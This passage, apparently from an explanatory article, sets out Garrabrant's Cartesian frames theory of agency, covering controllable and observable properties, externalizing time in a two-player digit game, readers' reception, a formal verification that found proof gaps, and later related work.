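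The same thing would happen to the umbrella carrier if W included whether it had looked out of the window. "Carry without looking" and "look, then carry because it is raining" would lead to different worlds, so rain would no longer be observable to a carrier that could also decide without looking. The internal state of any physical agent presumably depends on whether it checked a fact or chose its action in advance. So the definition seems to work only if W leaves out at least some of the agent's own workings. If W described every atom in the room, very little would probably be observable to a person there.

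### Yosef, Zoe and the three digits

The third case adds time. Two players, Yosef and Zoe, produce a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe sees it and picks the second, and Yosef sees that and picks the third. Zoe has four strategies: always pick 0, always pick 1, copy the first digit, or pick its opposite. Yosef has two choices for the first digit and, for each of them, four ways to respond to Zoe:

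| Yosef's option | Zoe: 0 | Zoe: 1 | Zoe: copy | Zoe: opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0, then 0** | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| **0, then 1** | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| **0, then copy Zoe** | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| **0, then opposite of Zoe** | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| **1, then 0** | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| **1, then 1** | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| **1, then copy Zoe** | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
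| **1, then opposite of Zoe** | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

Yosef learns the second digit before picking the third, but the second digit isn't observable in this frame because the last two columns each contain both of its values. For example, if Zoe copies the first digit, the second digit is 0 in the top four rows and 1 in the bottom four. To observe the second digit, Yosef would need policies such as "if the second digit is 1, start with 0; otherwise start with 1". He can't follow that policy if Zoe copies, because the second digit would then equal the first.

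The frame gives this answer because it combines Yosef's two moves into one choice. Yosef can use the second digit to decide the third but not the first. To separate the two moves, Garrabrant *externalizes* the first digit, moving that choice into the environment. Garrabrant and colleagues describe externalizing as taking one member out of a team and treating that member's choice as part of the remaining members' environment. Here the team is Yosef at the first move and Yosef at the third.

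Formally, we group Yosef's options by the first digit they produce, giving two groups of four. The environment now picks the group as well as Zoe's strategy, and the remaining agent needs one option ready from each group. This gives 4 × 4 = 16 options and 2 × 4 = 8 environment states. Half of the columns are duplicates, because once the first digit is fixed, copying it is the same as always picking 0 or always picking 1. After we merge them, there is one column for each possible pair of opening digits. Four of the sixteen rows are

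| Rule for the third digit | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always 0** | 000 | 010 | 100 | 110 |
| **Copy the second digit** | 000 | 011 | 100 | 111 |
| **Copy the first digit** | 000 | 010 | 101 | 111 |
| **1 only after 11** | 000 | 010 | 100 | 111 |

The other twelve rows cover the remaining ways the third digit can depend on the first two. The agent can therefore choose any policy conditional on the first two digits, so the second digit is observable.

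Yosef loses a choice but ends up with twice as many options. In the original frame, an option that starts with 0 doesn't need a plan for what to do after a 1, so there are 4 + 4 = 8 options. Once the environment chooses the first digit, Yosef needs a plan for both cases, so there are 4 × 4 = 16.

Garrabrant turns this into a general definition. If each possible world is a complete history, a moment in time corresponds to a partition T that puts two histories in the same part when they agree up to that moment. A partition V is *observable after time T* if it is observable in the frame we get by externalizing T. Later moments correspond to finer partitions, because histories that agree up to one moment may differ by a later one.

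As the partition gets finer, controllables can only disappear and observables can only be added. In this game there are 2⁸ = 256 properties, and the count goes as follows, with duplicate rows and columns merged:

| Yosef's position | Options | Environment states | Controllable | Observable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the first digit** | 8 | 4 | 162 | 2 |
| **After the first digit** | 16 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
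| **After the third digit** | 1 | 8 | 0 | 256 |

By the end Yosef has no decisions left and has become the powerless bystander, who controls nothing and trivially observes everything.

To see why controllables never increase, suppose the later Yosef has an option that guarantees S. That option works in every environment state, and those states now include every choice the earlier Yosef could have made. The earlier Yosef can therefore guarantee S by making any first move and then following that option. The same argument applies to preventing S, so the earlier Yosef controls every S that the later Yosef controls.

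If S was observable before we externalized anything, it is still observable for the later agent. Let q₀ and q₁ be two of the later agent's options, each of which picks out one member of every group of original options. Because S was observable, for each group some original option does "if S, do as q₀'s member does, otherwise do as q₁'s member does". In every environment state, this option leads to the same world as one of those two members, so it agrees with them about everything up to time T. It therefore belongs to the same group, and the later agent can pick it. Doing this for every group gives the later agent an option that acts as q₀ if S and as q₁ otherwise. A similar argument works between any two later times.

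Garrabrant accordingly describes the passage of time as giving up control of the world in return for the ability to condition on it. But an agent can gain the ability to condition on an event before the event happens. Externalizing the first two digits gives the same frame as externalizing only the first, since Yosef doesn't choose the second. So the second digit counts as observable as soon as Yosef has made the first move, even though Zoe hasn't picked it yet, because every choice Yosef still has to make can depend on it.

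## How readers checked, used and questioned the definitions

Garrabrant published the sequence partly to find collaborators. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, he wrote that it would be a good outcome if a decent-sized group on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum began using Cartesian frames as readily as the cybernetic agent model.

LessWrong's editors featured the first post within three days. In their notice, they called the theory a far better answer to the problems of "Embedded Agency" than the cybernetic model, and praised the philosophical explanations that came with the mathematics. In the site's later review of posts from 2020, Ben Pace gave it +9, the highest possible vote. Pace had read the mathematics several times without getting the idea, until some examples helped Pace understand it. Pace valued having a precise sense in which someone can have more or less agency, based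 on how many facts they can force to be true. Pace added that people have no agency over a fact they can't imagine being false, which is close to the reason a controllable property must be preventable as well as ensurable.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, devoted an issue of the Alignment Newsletter to the sequence and found observables the most interesting part. Shah already liked the idea that observing something means being able to make one's decisions depend on it. The new insight was that an observable property must be entirely under the environment's control, which is the lemma that rules out mixed columns. Shah also judges foundational theories by whether their main results can be explained without difficult notation. Most of the sequence met this standard, since Shah could reconstruct convincing arguments for many of the theorems while skipping most of the proofs. The general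 definition of a subagent did not meet it, and Shah left it out of the summary.

### An all-or-nothing test

Shah warned readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network. A frame takes the agent as given, and the newsletter's own example treats the atmosphere as one:

| | Ice sheets melt | Ice sheets stay |
|---|---|---|
| **Trap sunlight** | hot | neutral |
| **Don't trap sunlight** | neutral | cool |

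The atmosphere can ensure "neutral or warmer" and can prevent "hot", but it controls nothing, because both rows contain "neutral". If the worlds recorded whether the atmosphere trapped sunlight, it would control that. Shah deliberately chose an unnatural example so that readers would think about the definitions rather than the story.

Shah also called observability "a very black-or-white criterion", since a single missing conditional policy rules it out. In Shah's own illustration, a neural network observes its inputs because its parameters can make its outputs depend on them in any way, but that is true only of an idealized network. A single artificial neuron, for example, can fail to observe an input. Suppose it adds up two weighted yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 if the total passes a threshold. In the corresponding frame, each setting of the weights and threshold is an option, each pair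 of inputs is an environment state, and the worlds record the inputs and the output. The neuron can compute 14 of the 16 functions from two such inputs to an output. It can copy the second input or output its opposite, but it can't copy the second input when the first is 1 and output the opposite otherwise. The first input is therefore unobservable, even though the neuron receives it directly.

Garrabrant suggested two ways to loosen the test for observability. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* mentions one, in which an agent *distinguishes* two non-overlapping properties S and T if, for any options a₀ and a₁, it has an option that acts as a₀ in S, as a₁ in T, and as one or the other in worlds that belong to neither. Suppose the weather can be rain, drizzle or sun, and the umbrella carrier can tell only wet from dry. Rain is unobservable, because the carrier can't treat it differently from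 drizzle, but the carrier still distinguishes rain from sun.

The other suggestion was to require only certain kinds of conditional policies, such as continuous ones. Garrabrant hoped that this would let two players choose probabilities while each knows the other's choice. If any response were allowed, the first player might try to match the second while the second tried to differ from the first, and no pair of choices would satisfy both. If both responses are continuous, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that some pair does. Garrabrant did not develop either suggestion.

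### What a formal check found

When Ramana Kumar refuted the claim about the controllables of a sum, Garrabrant replied that this was the danger of "trivial" proofs, a label the sequence uses often. Kumar later formalized the results in higher-order logic, which lets a computer check every step. The original definition of observability held up, but there were faults in the proofs that the later versions (the product, the team, and internalizing followed by externalizing) are equivalent to it.

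Two of the faults involved empty sets. If W is empty, a partition of it has no parts, so the only way to assign an option to each part is to assign nothing. The definition by conditional policies still requires an option that carries out this empty assignment, which the agent may not have, while the definition by subsets does not. Garrabrant fixed this by requiring W to have at least one world.

The other empty case, a frame with no options and no environment states, observes every partition according to the product version. But a team of two copies of this frame has one environment state, because there is exactly one way to match up two empty lists. The team is therefore not equivalent to the original frame. Kumar confirmed that the team version works once it makes an exception for agents with no options.

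A more substantial gap was in how the proof merged cases. In the meteor example, one can assume rain, sun, or "no meteor", which covers both. The proof treated the "no meteor" frame as identical, apart from labels, to the product of the other two. Kumar pointed out that this is impossible if the agent has more than one option, since the product of two four-row frames has sixteen rows. Garrabrant then claimed only that the frames are equivalent, and Kumar, with Shah's help, proved this for any two non-overlapping observable properties.

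Kumar and Shah also repaired the step in the team proof that lists every environment state the team can face. The list was incomplete if a member's matrix contained duplicate columns. For example, if there are two identical rain columns, the rain member might face one copy when the sun member takes an umbrella and the other when the sun member leaves it at home. The omitted states don't affect the outcome, and merging duplicate columns before starting the proof removes them.

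Kumar restricted the formalization to finite frames. The logic required all the frames over W to form a set, but the theory also builds new frames out of old ones, including frames whose options are morphisms. Any logic would need some limit on size, because if every possible frame were allowed, any collection of frames could serve as the options of a new frame. There would then be at least as many frames as collections of frames, contradicting Cantor's theorem. Garrabrant thought the restriction mattered little, because he had mostly imagined finite cases.

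### Can W describe the physical world?

A commenter on the first post asked what happens if every pairing of an option with an environment state leads to a different world. The matrix would then only record which option and state were paired. For the theory to be interesting, some pairings have to lead to the same world, but the microscopic laws of physics don't necessarily merge distinct states. The commenter concluded that W must be a simplified description made to suit a particular agent, and asked why one would keep the same W while redrawing the agent's boundary. The commenter guessed that this helps to model agents that contain subagents, and Garrabrant replied only that the guess was right.

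That explains why frames should share a W, but it doesn't answer the rest of the objection, which is much more serious for observation than for control. Suppose no world appears twice in the matrix, and S holds in some columns and fails in others. An option that does "if S, do as a₀; otherwise do as a₁" must lead to the same world as a₀ in some columns and the same world as a₁ in others. But if no world appears twice, an option that matches another in even one column is the same option, so this one would have to be both a₀ and a₁. An agent with two or more options can therefore observe only properties that hold throughout the matrix or nowhere in it. The carrier who can't see the weather has such a matrix but still controls the umbrella.

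Garrabrant listed as worth studying an intermediate case in which a world may appear more than once, but its appearances must fill a rectangle, made up of every cell where certain rows meet certain columns. All the umbrella matrices meet this condition, but a game from Shah's newsletter does not. In the game, Alice and Bob can each press a red button, and W records only whether anyone pressed it, so "pressed" fills three of the four cells in Alice's matrix. Shah notes that one can't recover the team's frame from Alice's and Bob's, because neither frame rules out a third person who might press the button. Recording who pressed it solves the problem. Garrabrant expected to be able to prove much more about frames that meet the rectangle condition, because their worlds are detailed enough to fit the division into agent and environment.

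### The gaps Garrabrant named

At the end of the sequence, Garrabrant listed what the theory still lacked. He thought that adding utilities might yield results about what agents should do. Garrabrant and colleagues later wrote that utilities seemed fairly easy to add, and that a probability measure over environment states would make it possible to say that an agent maximizes expected utility.

He called logical uncertainty a major open problem. This is uncertainty about facts that already follow from what one knows, such as a distant digit of pi. A Cartesian frame starts from a set of possible worlds, but a world in which that digit is different isn't possible. The AI that tests for primes avoids the difficulty only because it might receive different numbers. If it always received the same number, the matrix would have a single column and could not represent the AI's ignorance of the answer.

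Garrabrant also thought that much of what he wanted from frames had to do with time, which he had barely explored. He suspected that learning something gives an agent observables in much the same way as removing detail from W does, and he hoped to unify the two. A reader offered evidence against this. In the example of the prime-testing AI, changing "cold" to "hot" in every world makes primality observable, just as deleting the temperature does. Externalizing part of the AI's decision can't produce the same frame, because it never removes a world from the matrix, so the cold worlds would still be there. Externalizing the choice of whether to heat up doesn't even make primality observable, because an AI already committed to staying cold still can't answer correctly in both columns.

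### Later work

By June 2021 Garrabrant had turned to finite factored sets, a theory of time that he explained in his interview with Filan. A factorization of a set is a collection of partitions such that choosing one part from each partition always picks out exactly one element. For example, the four umbrella worlds factor into "umbrella or no umbrella" and "rain or sun". Garrabrant mostly thinks of the factors as independent sources of randomness that determine the other variables.

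The new theory addresses a problem closely related to the conflict between control and observation. Suppose Filan faces Omega, an imaginary agent that predicts his choices, and he can simulate Omega well enough to see some of what it predicts. If he could see a complete prediction of his own choice, he could do the opposite. The proof that nothing is both controllable and observable works the same way. Garrabrant answers that Filan can see only a coarse description of his own reasoning, and that a coarse description never comes later than a detailed one. In 2020 he had already wanted to say something similar about an agent that receives a proof of what it will do. He thought that some details of the proof are not true inputs to the agent.

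The 2021 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues covers only part of the theory, namely acts, levels of description and subagents. Its main text defines neither controllables nor observables. Its introduction quotes the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases", which is close to ensurability. Garrabrant and colleagues also propose applying frames to Leonard Savage's problem of small worlds, which is whether the best act in a simplified description is still the best in a fuller one. The prime-testing AI is an example of how it may not be, since computing the answer looks best until the description includes the energy that the computation uses.

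Stuart Armstrong showed in February 2021 how to treat Cartesian frames as a case of "generalised models", another formalism for describing the world. The clearest later use of the two definitions themselves is in Marks's *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024), which treats a language model as a simulator of many agents. Marks replaces the two-dimensional matrix with an object that has one dimension per agent, and defines what each agent can control and observe. One agent's option and an environment state then determine the world only if the environment state includes the other agents' choices. If the environment state is read that way, Marks's definitions are Garrabrant's, applied to each agent's own frame.

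Marks's main addition is a probabilistic counterpart to ensurability. A property is *manageable* for an agent if some option makes it true with at least a chosen probability θ, given how the other agents behave. This must hold in every environment state, so even a one-in-a-million chance of a meteor would make carrying an umbrella unmanageable, unless the meteor counted as another agent's choice. Marks does not make observability probabilistic.

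More than fifty posts and comments on LessWrong and its sister forum link to the first post in the sequence, including the eleven other posts in the sequence. The rest include two of Andrew Critch's 2022 posts on "boundaries" and a November 2025 overview of AI safety interventions. A writer can link to the sequence without needing its definitions, and nobody seems to have built on either definition in 2025 or 2026.
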